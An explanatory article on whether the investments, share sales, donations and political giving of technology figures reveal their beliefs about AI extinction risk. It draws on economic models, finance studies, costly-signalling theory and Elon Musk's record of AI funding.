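# Inferring AI risk attitudes from the investments and philanthropy of technology figures

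## What money is taken to show about views of AI risk

Technology executives, investors and donors disagree in public about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and since the 2010s journalists, critics, lawyers and rivals have tried to infer their real views from what they do with their money. The attempt is tempting because some of the people best known for warning of this danger founded, fund or partly own the companies that build the technology. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the leading AI laboratories, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times'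 *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. In November 2026 Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of its own shares under a prospectus that included a warning of "existential risks to humanity", according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

People draw very different conclusions from this record. When Amodei published an essay in September 2026 asking the industry to slow down, the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found reactions ranging from the claim that it was a marketing ploy ahead of a share sale to the complaint that it asked for far too little.

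### Belief, tolerance and motive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that researchers who study AI's present harms sometimes use "existential" more widely, to include threats to the existence of particular people or communities. The arguments about money nearly always concern the narrower sense.

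A stake is any financial interest in AI, such as shares, options, a fund holding or a supplier contract. It creates a conflict of interest if it could sway the holder's judgement, whether or not it does, so saying that someone has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of anything. Optimists about AI risk have such conflicts too. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and owns a large part of it, opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

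Commentators who infer people's views of AI risk from how they invest or donate tend to conflate risk belief, risk tolerance and motive. Risk belief is the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom). Amodei has put his at 10–25%. Risk tolerance is how large a chance of catastrophe someone will accept for a given gain. Two researchers may both put the probability of disaster at 10%, but only one may think that cures for major diseases would justify the risk. Motive is the reason a person acts. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would go ahead without him. Amodei's figure and Musk's explanation both appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal.

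Even the percentages are hard to compare, because they don't all refer to the same outcome or time frame. Amodei's is the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction and has no date attached. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

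Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, illustrates the difference between tolerating AI risk and believing it is low. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Page regards superintelligent AI as "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist". If that report is right, an observer could learn nothing from what Page funds about how likely he thinks extinction is, because he might fund the same research either way.

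### Financial acts that people read as evidence

| Act | What observers commonly infer | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in an AI company | The investor thinks the danger is small | The investor wants a say in the company, or expects growth before any disaster |
| Founding one | The founder does not believe the warnings | The founder expects someone less careful to build the same thing |
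| Holding shares | Confidence in the company and the future | The holder cannot sell yet, or wants to keep a vote |
| Selling shares | Doubt, or a rush to cash in | Taxes, a house, too much wealth in one place |
| Refusing equity | Independence from the profit motive | The person is already rich, or gains in other ways |
| Donating to safety work | Real concern | Reputation, or access to officials and researchers |
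| Pledging to give wealth away | Money is not the motive | The pledge costs nothing until the money moves |
| Political giving | A wish to block or shape AI rules | The donor cares more about other policies |

The inferences in the middle column often go beyond the evidence. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that OpenAI recently let current and former staff sell up to $30 million of shares each, and that more than 600 people made $6.6 billion between them. It presents the sales as contradicting the company's warnings. But staff would have had good reason to sell whether or not they feared AI.

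Political donations are mostly evidence of donors' views on policy. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to what it considered misguided regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites an expert who said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The donations did not show how likely the firm's partners thought extinction from AI was.

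### Sincere warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He denied that the alarm was a publicity exercise, saying he had heard executives and senior researchers privately express fears that they soften for the press. His testimony carries some weight because he also criticised his former employers, accusing both of gambling with people's lives.

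He also explained why people with such fears would keep working on AI. He thinks many staff at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake, while those at Anthropic have, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore reach advanced AI first. On this reading, concern about AI risk leads a founder to seek billions, because staying at the front requires that much spending on computing power.

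Whether a safety-minded company adds to the danger depends on what would have happened without it. If a rival would have built the same system at the same date with less care, the company adds little danger and may remove some. But if having one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry, the company adds danger. A founder can be sincere and still be wrong about which case applies.

Employees and allies of the AI laboratories tend to take the warnings as sincere, and so do some of the fiercest opponents of AI development. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who wants an indefinite international moratorium, told The Indian Express that the danger is an "open secret". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* noted that Anthropic's supporters point to Amodei's long history of warnings.

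If a technology figure's warnings about AI risk are sincere, one would expect them to begin before the person could profit from them and to match what the person says in private. One would also expect the person to make some sacrifice when safety and income conflict, such as delaying a product, and to support rules that bind their own company as tightly as its competitors.

### Warnings the speaker does not believe

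US President Donald Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that he also asked whether business leaders had ever before lobbied for rules that would ruin their own companies. His question implies that they never have and are not doing so now. The everyday version of the argument is that nobody who thought a machine might kill their children would build it.

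The argument that people who invest in AI don't really believe it is dangerous relies on a rarely stated premise, that anyone who did would refuse to take part. This is true of someone with a low risk tolerance who also thinks abstaining would help, but not of someone who accepts a 10% chance of disaster in return for enormous benefits, or who thinks disaster is at least as likely without their involvement.

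The New Republic's argument from Amodei's proposals was stronger than its argument from his stake. Early in 2026 he was recommending transparency laws, research into the inner workings of AI models, industry coordination and progressive taxation. The magazine's writer called these reasonable but too mild for a man who truly expected civilisation-threatening systems within a year or two. The same article then concedes that everyone in the race understands the dangers and that none of them can risk stopping, which is close to accepting that their concern is sincere. By September Amodei was asking for more, in an essay that proposed outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory, agreed limits on the pace of progress, and negotiations with China that might end in a full pause. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within two days. A column in The New Indian Express observed that their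 endorsements named no rate of progress and so did not require them to give anything up.

If a technology figure doesn't believe their own warnings about AI, their private messages and internal plans should be calmer than their speeches, their warnings should fade once they begin to cost money, and they should support limits in general while fighting each particular one. Wei and colleagues found that many AI firms back regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. This is some evidence of disbelief, but a firm can privately oppose a bill over its cost or drafting even if its executives fear extinction.

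### Warnings that serve the business

Other critics focus less on what executives believe than on who gains from their warnings. Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of extinction makes a company's products sound powerful, helps it recruit, attracts investment, and draws attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance. The linguist Emily Bender described the warnings to the BBC as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

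Some financial analysts think attention to AI's dangers can help a company sell its shares. In September 2026, Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that such attention is "what you want" during a roadshow, when a company pitches its shares to investors (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). The logic is that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments must buy it to defend themselves. Some investors feared instead that alarm might prompt the White House to take a stake in the company.

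Critics also point to timing. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers, and seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. This is weak evidence of planning, since a company that warns often and raises money several times a year will sometimes do both close together by chance. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, leaves open whether extinction talk causes hype and investment at all, and argues that such talk strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

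The more political version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that are meant to restrain them. In the classic 1971 statement of the theory, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than officials, and resources are concentrated. In Stigler's model, established firms welcome strict rules because they keep out competitors. For example, a large company could easily afford a hypothetical $50 million licence that a start-up could not.

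David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of exploiting fears about AI for its own advantage. In October 2025 he said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a remark that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reprinted with approval. Some months earlier he had called superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry, but one that people were hyping far past the evidence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued more fully that a coordinated slowdown would let unprofitable laboratories cut their spending without fear of being overtaken and would burden open-source competitors. Sincere advocates can unknowingly help such a scheme. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers who profited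 from the alcohol bans that preachers demanded, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

The research on capture gives this accusation only partial support. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence producing an outcome against the public interest, so lobbying that fails or leads to good rules does not count. Most of the AI policy experts they interviewed, in 17 sessions in early 2024, worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and one of those thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 mechanisms of capture, including political contributions and officials' ownership of company shares, and looked for them in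 100 news articles. The most common justifications they found were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). Their coding involved a good deal of judgement, and the two readers of each article agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 before discussion. Most of the articles also predate the 2026 calls for a slowdown.

Accusations of regulatory capture call for caution for two further reasons. The accusers have stakes too, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations, citing Andreessen Horowitz among others. The Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, which The New Indian Express called a hole in the capture story, since firms do not usually capture a government that is punishing them. That objection may be weaker than it looks, because a company can seek favourable rules and fail to get them.

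Speakers who warn about AI risk for publicity would probably do so mostly around product launches and funding rounds, emphasize the power of their own products, and stop when the warnings frighten customers. Those seeking regulatory capture would probably ask for specific rules that their company already meets and smaller rivals cannot, and oppose liability and anything else that would burden their own company.

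### A stake that buys influence

Investors and donors who worry about AI sometimes say they funded its developers to gain influence over them. Staff who stay at a laboratory they consider dangerous often give a similar reason. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is unconvinced. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he welcomed Anthropic's warnings but asked whether a worried person should join the more careful company in the hope that it wins, or simply try to slow everyone down.

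The claim that someone invested in an AI company to influence its approach to safety is easier to check than most, because influence usually leaves records. If the claim is true, one would expect the stake to come with a board seat, voting rights or contractual terms, and the holder to use them when safety and profit conflict. One would also expect the holder to leave, or at least complain, if nothing changed. A small passive holding in a fund fits this explanation poorly, however worried its owner is.

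### From small donations to stock listings

Donors funded work on AI risk well before AI companies had much to sell. In the 2000s, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel supported the Singularity Institute, a tiny nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human machines. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, later gave to it too. Musk donated $10 million for safety research in 2015 and helped found OpenAI the same year. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to direct giving, became a major source of funds. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) noted that important figures in the industry were taking superintelligence seriously, and argued that the rich had little reason to expect to escape its dangers.

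Suspicion of AI risk warnings grew as more money went into AI. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and within months Musk had launched xAI. The extinction statement followed in May, and public accusations of regulatory capture became more common that year. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June 2026 both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock listings within a fortnight. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not list that year because of "everything happening with safety". Hindustan Times took the remark as a dig at Anthropic, and The American Conservative suggested that the delay had more to do with OpenAI's growing losses.

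## How a belief can be estimated from a financial choice

OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 fits both concern about safety, as Altman said, and concern about losses, as a critic suggested. Economists face the same ambiguity when they use revealed preference, their basic method of inferring what people want or believe from what they choose. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 as a way to study consumers without asking them how satisfied they felt. A shopper who could afford either apples or pears and buys the apples reveals a preference for apples at those prices.

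Uncertainty makes this harder, because a choice then depends on both belief and taste. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may just hate getting wet. Economists can often separate the two by offering a prize worth the same whether or not the event happens. Someone who prefers $100 if it rains tomorrow to $100 if a coin lands heads thinks the chance of rain is above 50%. This test can't be run for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to use the prize if extinction happened.

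### Why the size of an investment does not reveal a risk belief

Suppose an investor has wealth W, and that the investor's satisfaction, or utility, is the natural logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. A bet doubles whatever the investor stakes with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4. Separately, humanity dies out with probability q before the investor can spend anything. If the investor stakes a share f of wealth, expected utility is:

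(1 − q) × [0.6 ln(W(1 + f)) + 0.4 ln(W(1 − f))] + q × D

D is the utility of extinction. It can be any number, however terrible, but it does not depend on f, because money is worth nothing to the investor in that case. The best stake is the one at which a slightly larger f would add nothing:

(1 − q) × [0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f)] = 0

Unless extinction is certain, dividing both sides by (1 − q) gives 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), so f = 0.2. The investor should stake 20% of wealth whether the chance of extinction is 0%, 10% or 50%. A higher chance makes the bet matter less, since the investor is less likely to enjoy the winnings, but it does not change the best stake.

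The 20% figure comes from logarithmic utility, but the chance of extinction cancels out for any utility function. Economists measure caution by relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 2 would stake about 10%, whatever the chance of extinction. We can therefore learn about the odds and the investor's caution from the size of the stake, but not about p(doom).

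The result depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail. One is that the odds of winning, if humanity survives, are the same whatever the risk of extinction. This may not hold for AI shares. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same futures in which it makes people much richer. Suppose that 10 of the 60 percentage points of winning become extinction, so that the investor wins with probability 50%, loses with probability 40% and dies with probability 10%. The chance of winning given survival falls to five in nine, and the best stake falls to 11%. Fear of extinction does reduce the investment here, but an investor with no such fear and a slightly lower opinion of the company would choose the same stake.

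The algebra also assumes that the investor can't spend anything before the catastrophe. If the investor can spend some wealth beforehand and the rest afterwards, and values both equally, the best share to spend early is 1/(2 − q). The investor should still stake 20% of whatever is left.

| Chance of extinction | Share of wealth to spend beforehand | Share of savings to stake on the bet |
|---|---|---|
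| 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 53% | 20% |
| 50% | 67% | 20% |

Spending therefore rises only a little as the investor's estimate of extinction risk increases. Even at a 50% chance of extinction, the investor keeps a third of the money, because they are equally likely to survive and need it.

### When taking part changes the risk

The remaining assumption is that the purchase itself leaves the risk unchanged. This is reasonable for someone who buys a few listed shares from another shareholder, but not for the founder of a leading AI company. A founder has to consider counterfactual effect, meaning how much an act changes what would otherwise have happened.

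Suppose a founder values humanity's survival at 1 and extinction at 0. If humanity survives, the company also brings the founder an extra benefit b, such as wealth, influence or the satisfaction of speeding up medical research. If the risk of extinction is 20% when the founder stays out, staying out is worth 0.80. If the founder thinks that taking part would cut the risk to 19%, building is worth 0.81 × (1 + b), so the founder has a reason to build even when b is zero.

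If the founder thinks that taking part would raise the risk to 21%, building is worth 0.79 × (1 + b), which is more than 0.80 only if b is more than about 1.3% of the value of survival. A founder with a high risk tolerance might accept that trade, while a cautious one with the same belief about the risk would refuse it.

The starting level of risk has little effect on the choice. A founder who thinks that building would raise the risk from 5% to 6% needs a benefit of 1.1% to go ahead, and one who thinks it would raise the risk from 50% to 51% needs 2%. A tenfold difference in p(doom) therefore less than doubles the required benefit. An observer will learn more about why someone started an AI company by asking what the founder thought rivals would do than by asking for a probability of doom. But the belief that one's own involvement makes things safer is also a convenient one, and no market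 price or public record measures it.

### How much extinction risk people might accept

Jones's model shows how much risk tolerance can vary among people who agree about the facts. He imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up" and serve only to illustrate the trade-off. The society should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption (the 10% gain divided by the 1% risk). Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States today at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six.

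As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and life becomes worth more relative to consumption. With logarithmic utility, this ratio rises so slowly that it reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the society runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the ratio reaches ten after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

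Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society adopts the technology once and either dies immediately or enjoys the benefits. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble would still be worthwhile.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
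| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The prospect of infinite wealth hardly raises the risk of death that cautious people should accept from AI, because their utility has a ceiling that they are already near. The prospect of a longer life raises it a great deal, since extra years of life and the risk of death are measured in the same units. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 who believes the risk is 10% should reject AI that only makes people richer but accept AI that also doubles lifespans. A person who presses ahead reveals only that they believe the risk is below the highest level they would accept, which could be 2% for one person and more than 90% for another.

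Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With a relative risk aversion of 3 and much less discounting of the future, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Concern for the distant future therefore doesn't necessarily make someone cautious about AI.

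The same formulas can be applied to one very rich person who thinks only of their own life. Someone who spends 1,000 times the US average and has a relative risk aversion of 2 is within about 0.01% of the highest utility that money can provide, so no fortune could compensate them for an extra 1-percentage-point risk of death. With logarithmic utility, spending about 14% more would make up for a 1% chance of death. This weakens the common suggestion that billionaires are simply gambling everyone's lives for more money. Either their utility keeps rising with wealth far beyond the point where most economists think it flattens, or they want something else, such as longer lives, influence or benefits for other people, or they don't think their involvement raises the risk.

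There are good reasons not to treat Jones's percentages as estimates of anyone's actual attitude. His planner regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones accepts that many people would disagree and set lower limits on acceptable risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses similar utility functions, warns that these functions also assume people's willingness to accept existential risk follows from their attitude to ordinary changes in consumption. But someone could be relaxed about losing half their savings and still refuse any avoidable risk to humanity.

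### Chief executives who held on to their options

Finance researchers have tried to measure how optimistic chief executives are. Many chief executives receive stock options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a price set in advance. Their salary, reputation and options all depend on one company, so a cautious executive should cash in options once the share price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, looked for executives at 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994 who kept their options past that point.

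In their best-known measure, Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they held a stock option into its final year, typically the tenth. The median such option let its owner buy shares for less than a third of their market price, so waiting left a large gain dependent on a single company's fortunes. Of 661 executives, 85 waited this long. Malmendier and Tate found that investment at these executives' companies rose and fell more closely with available cash than at other companies, as one would expect if the executives thought the stock market undervalued their company and so disliked raising money by selling new shares.

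The main rival explanation is that these executives had inside knowledge. Malmendier and Tate tested this with executives who had held on to options even though, after five years, the stock was at least 67% above the purchase price. If they had been acting on inside knowledge, they should have done well by waiting, but they beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, only 46% of the time.

Other explanations for holding options late are harder to exclude. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) notes that executives may hold options to defer tax, because their board forbids a sale, because they have hedged the risk elsewhere, or because they don't mind risk. The paper compares the measure with a consulting firm's four-hour interviews of candidates for senior jobs. The late holders scored lower on general ability, analytical skill and openness to criticism,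 which supports the overconfidence interpretation. But only 67 of the candidates went on to run public companies, and only nine of those were late holders. The measure also partly reflects how boards pay executives. *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) updates the measure and classes around 40% of executives as overconfident, up from about 20% in the older data. It suggests that the spread of option pay may explain some of the difference.

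The 67% benchmark assumes a relative risk aversion of 3, so even this method can estimate a belief only by first assuming a risk preference. In Jones's model, people with that degree of caution would accept no more than a 1.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. If an AI founder is equally cautious, the founder must think the risk is tiny, expect much longer lives, or believe the technology will arrive anyway. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations, because an option pays nothing if everyone is dead. A founder who never sells may be very optimistic about the company's value in futures where a stock market still exists, but we can't infer from the holding how likely the founder thinks those futures are.

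### Bankers who bought houses before the crash

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people suspected that bankers had knowingly sold bad mortgage investments. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this using public records of the bankers' own house purchases. They sampled 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of packaging mortgages into investments, mostly from the guest list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared the managers' purchases with those of 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who didn't work on housing.

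Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more. The managers studied did neither, and in 2005 they made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts. The gap remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes, although the gaps in 2004 and 2006 were smaller and could be due to chance. Over the decade, the managers' housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts'.

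Another possible explanation is that the managers were spending their bonuses. Average income at the time of purchase rose by 37% for the securitisation managers between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that anyone who expected the boom to end would have bought a house that was modest for their current pay. They found little sign of this, though the data were noisy. Some managers may also have bet against housing through investments the researchers could not see, although such bets were difficult and expensive to make.

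Most discussions of AI money would be better if they used comparison groups and looked at purchases unrelated to people's jobs, as Cheng and colleagues did. They rejected trading in the employer's shares as evidence because loyalty affects it. Commentators on AI usually look at one famous person's shares, with no comparison group. The study is also a reason for caution about expertise, because the people closest to the market lost money on their own homes. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggests asking whether the bankers "got caught up in the hype". If an AI executive's personal finances showed confidence that the technology is safe, that would be evidence that the executive is sincere, but only weak evidence that the technology is safe.

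### What interest rates imply about expected AI

Interest rates reflect the saving decisions of millions of people, so they might show what investors as a whole expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise sharply if investors expect AI either to transform the economy or to kill everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to be dead, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

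In the textbook version of this argument, the real interest rate equals people's impatience, plus their relative risk aversion multiplied by expected growth, plus the annual chance of death. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and relative risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, the rate rises to 31%. If they expect ordinary growth and a 10% annual chance of extinction, it rises to 13%. Actual long-term rates have been far below both 13% and 31%.

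Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts covering 89 countries over about 30 years. They found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. In the blog post that began the project, they concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets are badly wrong about it. The puzzle remained in March 2026, when Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet visible in interest rates on a Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

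The main objection is that advanced AI might not raise interest rates at all. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI that automates most work raises growth from 2% to 11% while the return on safe investments falls to nearly zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprinted his abstract, in which he advises caution about reading expectations of AI from long-term bonds. People who fear that AI will take their wages have a reason to save more. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that expectations of AI push interest rates up, but the households in that model also accepted lower returns on productive capital because they thought wealth would bring strategic advantages later. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects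 AI to make today's goods cheaper may save less, while someone who expects it to produce new medicines may save more to afford them.

Even if Chow and colleagues are right, a high interest rate would not show whether investors expected a boom or an extinction, because both would raise it. Share prices are also hard to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that expected extinction should lower them, while expected growth has an unclear effect, since it may raise them but also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. A rising AI share price is therefore poor evidence that investors think AI is safe.

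### Saving, spending and disaster preparations

Personal saving and spending should reveal more about risk belief than shareholdings do, because people still benefit from money they spend before a catastrophe. A researcher who expected AI to end the world within ten years would have little reason to pay into a pension or save for a small child's university fees. These choices are also separate from the person's job, as housing choices were in the study of bankers. A good test would compare AI staff with software engineers of the same age and income at companies that don't build AI. As with interest rates, the result would still be ambiguous, because AI staff who expect to become rich would also save less.

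The method works badly for billionaires. They have more than they can easily spend, so a belief that the world will end soon may not change how they live. Heavy borrowing against their shares could be a sign of that belief, but in the United States it can also be a way to avoid the tax due on a sale.

Private disaster preparations, such as a bunker, a remote estate or a large store of food and medicine, are evidence that their owners believe in disasters that some people survive. They look like more direct evidence of belief because they help their owners only if something goes wrong. But a bunker, like a share certificate, would be worthless if AI killed everyone, so someone convinced of extinction has no reason to build one. A bunker is better evidence that its owner fears a pandemic, a war or the collapse of public order, some of which AI might help to cause.

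For the rich, such preparations are also very cheap. Suppose a shelter costs 0.1% of everything its owner will spend, or $10 million for someone with $10 billion. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's calculation, the shelter is worth buying if it raises the owner's chance of survival by at least one in 6,000. A remote estate may also be a pleasant place for a holiday. Preparations would be stronger evidence of belief if they required a real sacrifice, such as a salaried engineer moving a family away from a well-paid job and a good school.

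### Costly signals and cheap talk

People can also use money deliberately to show others what they believe. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because someone without that belief would find it too expensive. Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing and binds them to nothing, so a company that isn't worried about AI can issue the same warnings as one that is.

The economist Michael Spence explained how such signals work in a 1973 model of the job market. Employers can't see which applicants are able. They pay 2 to people they believe are able and 1 to everyone else. A year of education costs able people 0.5, because they find it easier, and costs the others 1. Suppose that employers treat one and a half years of education as proof of ability. An able person who studies ends up with 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. A less able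 person who studies ends up with only 0.5. So only the able people study, and employers can infer ability from the qualification even if the course taught nothing.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that delays a product for more safety testing. Suppose the delay costs $100 million in lost sales. A company that fears its own product values the reduction in risk at $60 million, so its net cost is $40 million. If a reputation for caution brings in $70 million through recruitment, customers and the goodwill of officials, only the worried company will delay. But if the reputation is worth $150 million, an unworried company will delay too, and observers won't be able to tell the two apart. So the more the public rewards careful behaviour, the less observers can infer from it about a company's beliefs, although the extra testing may still be useful.

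Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. *Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. This is broader than Spence's idea, because a promise can count even if the sender loses nothing by making it, provided that breaking it would hurt them.

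They describe four ways a company can create such a price. It can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, so that breaking the promise damages its reputation. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, such as by building expensive testing facilities. It can take on continuing costs, such as submitting to regular verification or letting others account for the chips in its data centres. It can also pay up front for something that may later earn the money back, such as research into making AI models easier to interpret. This last kind is the weakest evidence of worry about extinction, since a company that only wanted a better product might pay for it too.

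In one case study, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examine how companies released large language models. OpenAI published a "system card", a document describing a model's risks and tests, alongside GPT-4, and Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot Claude. The delay is closer to Spence's model, because Anthropic gave up early customers and publicity that it could not recover. But a company with an unfinished product or too few chips would also wait. The three researchers caution that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

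*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a sign of good intentions works only if the whole community uses it in the same way. If one company's "safety testing" means months of attacks by outside experts and another's means a week of checks by its own staff, people learn very little about either company from hearing that its model passed.

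## Elon Musk: donor, founder and litigant

Whether a gift or investment works as a costly signal depends on what the person stood to gain when they made it. Elon Musk's record is useful because over more than a decade he has invested in AI, donated to safety research, founded an AI company and supplied a rival one. He has also sued OpenAI, and the dispute made years of private emails public.

| Date | What Musk did | What he stood to gain from AI at the time |
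|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Invested in DeepMind | A small shareholding |
| January 2015 | Gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | Nothing direct, though Tesla, his car company, was working on automated driving |
| 2015–2017 | Gave OpenAI about $38 million | No shares in OpenAI |
| Autumn 2017 | Sought control of a for-profit OpenAI | More than half of the new company |
| March 2023 | Started xAI and signed the pause letter | A new competitor to OpenAI |
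| February 2026 | Merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company | Part of a business worth over $1 trillion |
| May 2026 | Agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month for SpaceX |
| June 2026 | Listed SpaceX on the stock market | A public price for his shares |

### Gifts and investments before xAI

Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in January 2014. That June he told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on a technology that could turn out to be dangerous, not for the return. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk invested $5 million and tried to organise a rival bid to stop Google from buying DeepMind. The attempted bid is consistent with an investor wanting influence, but it failed, and such a small holding could give him little beyond information.

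In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, which used the money for grants to AI safety researchers. Later that year he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports his testimony that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google-owned DeepMind. He has also said that one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI was an argument in which Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines.

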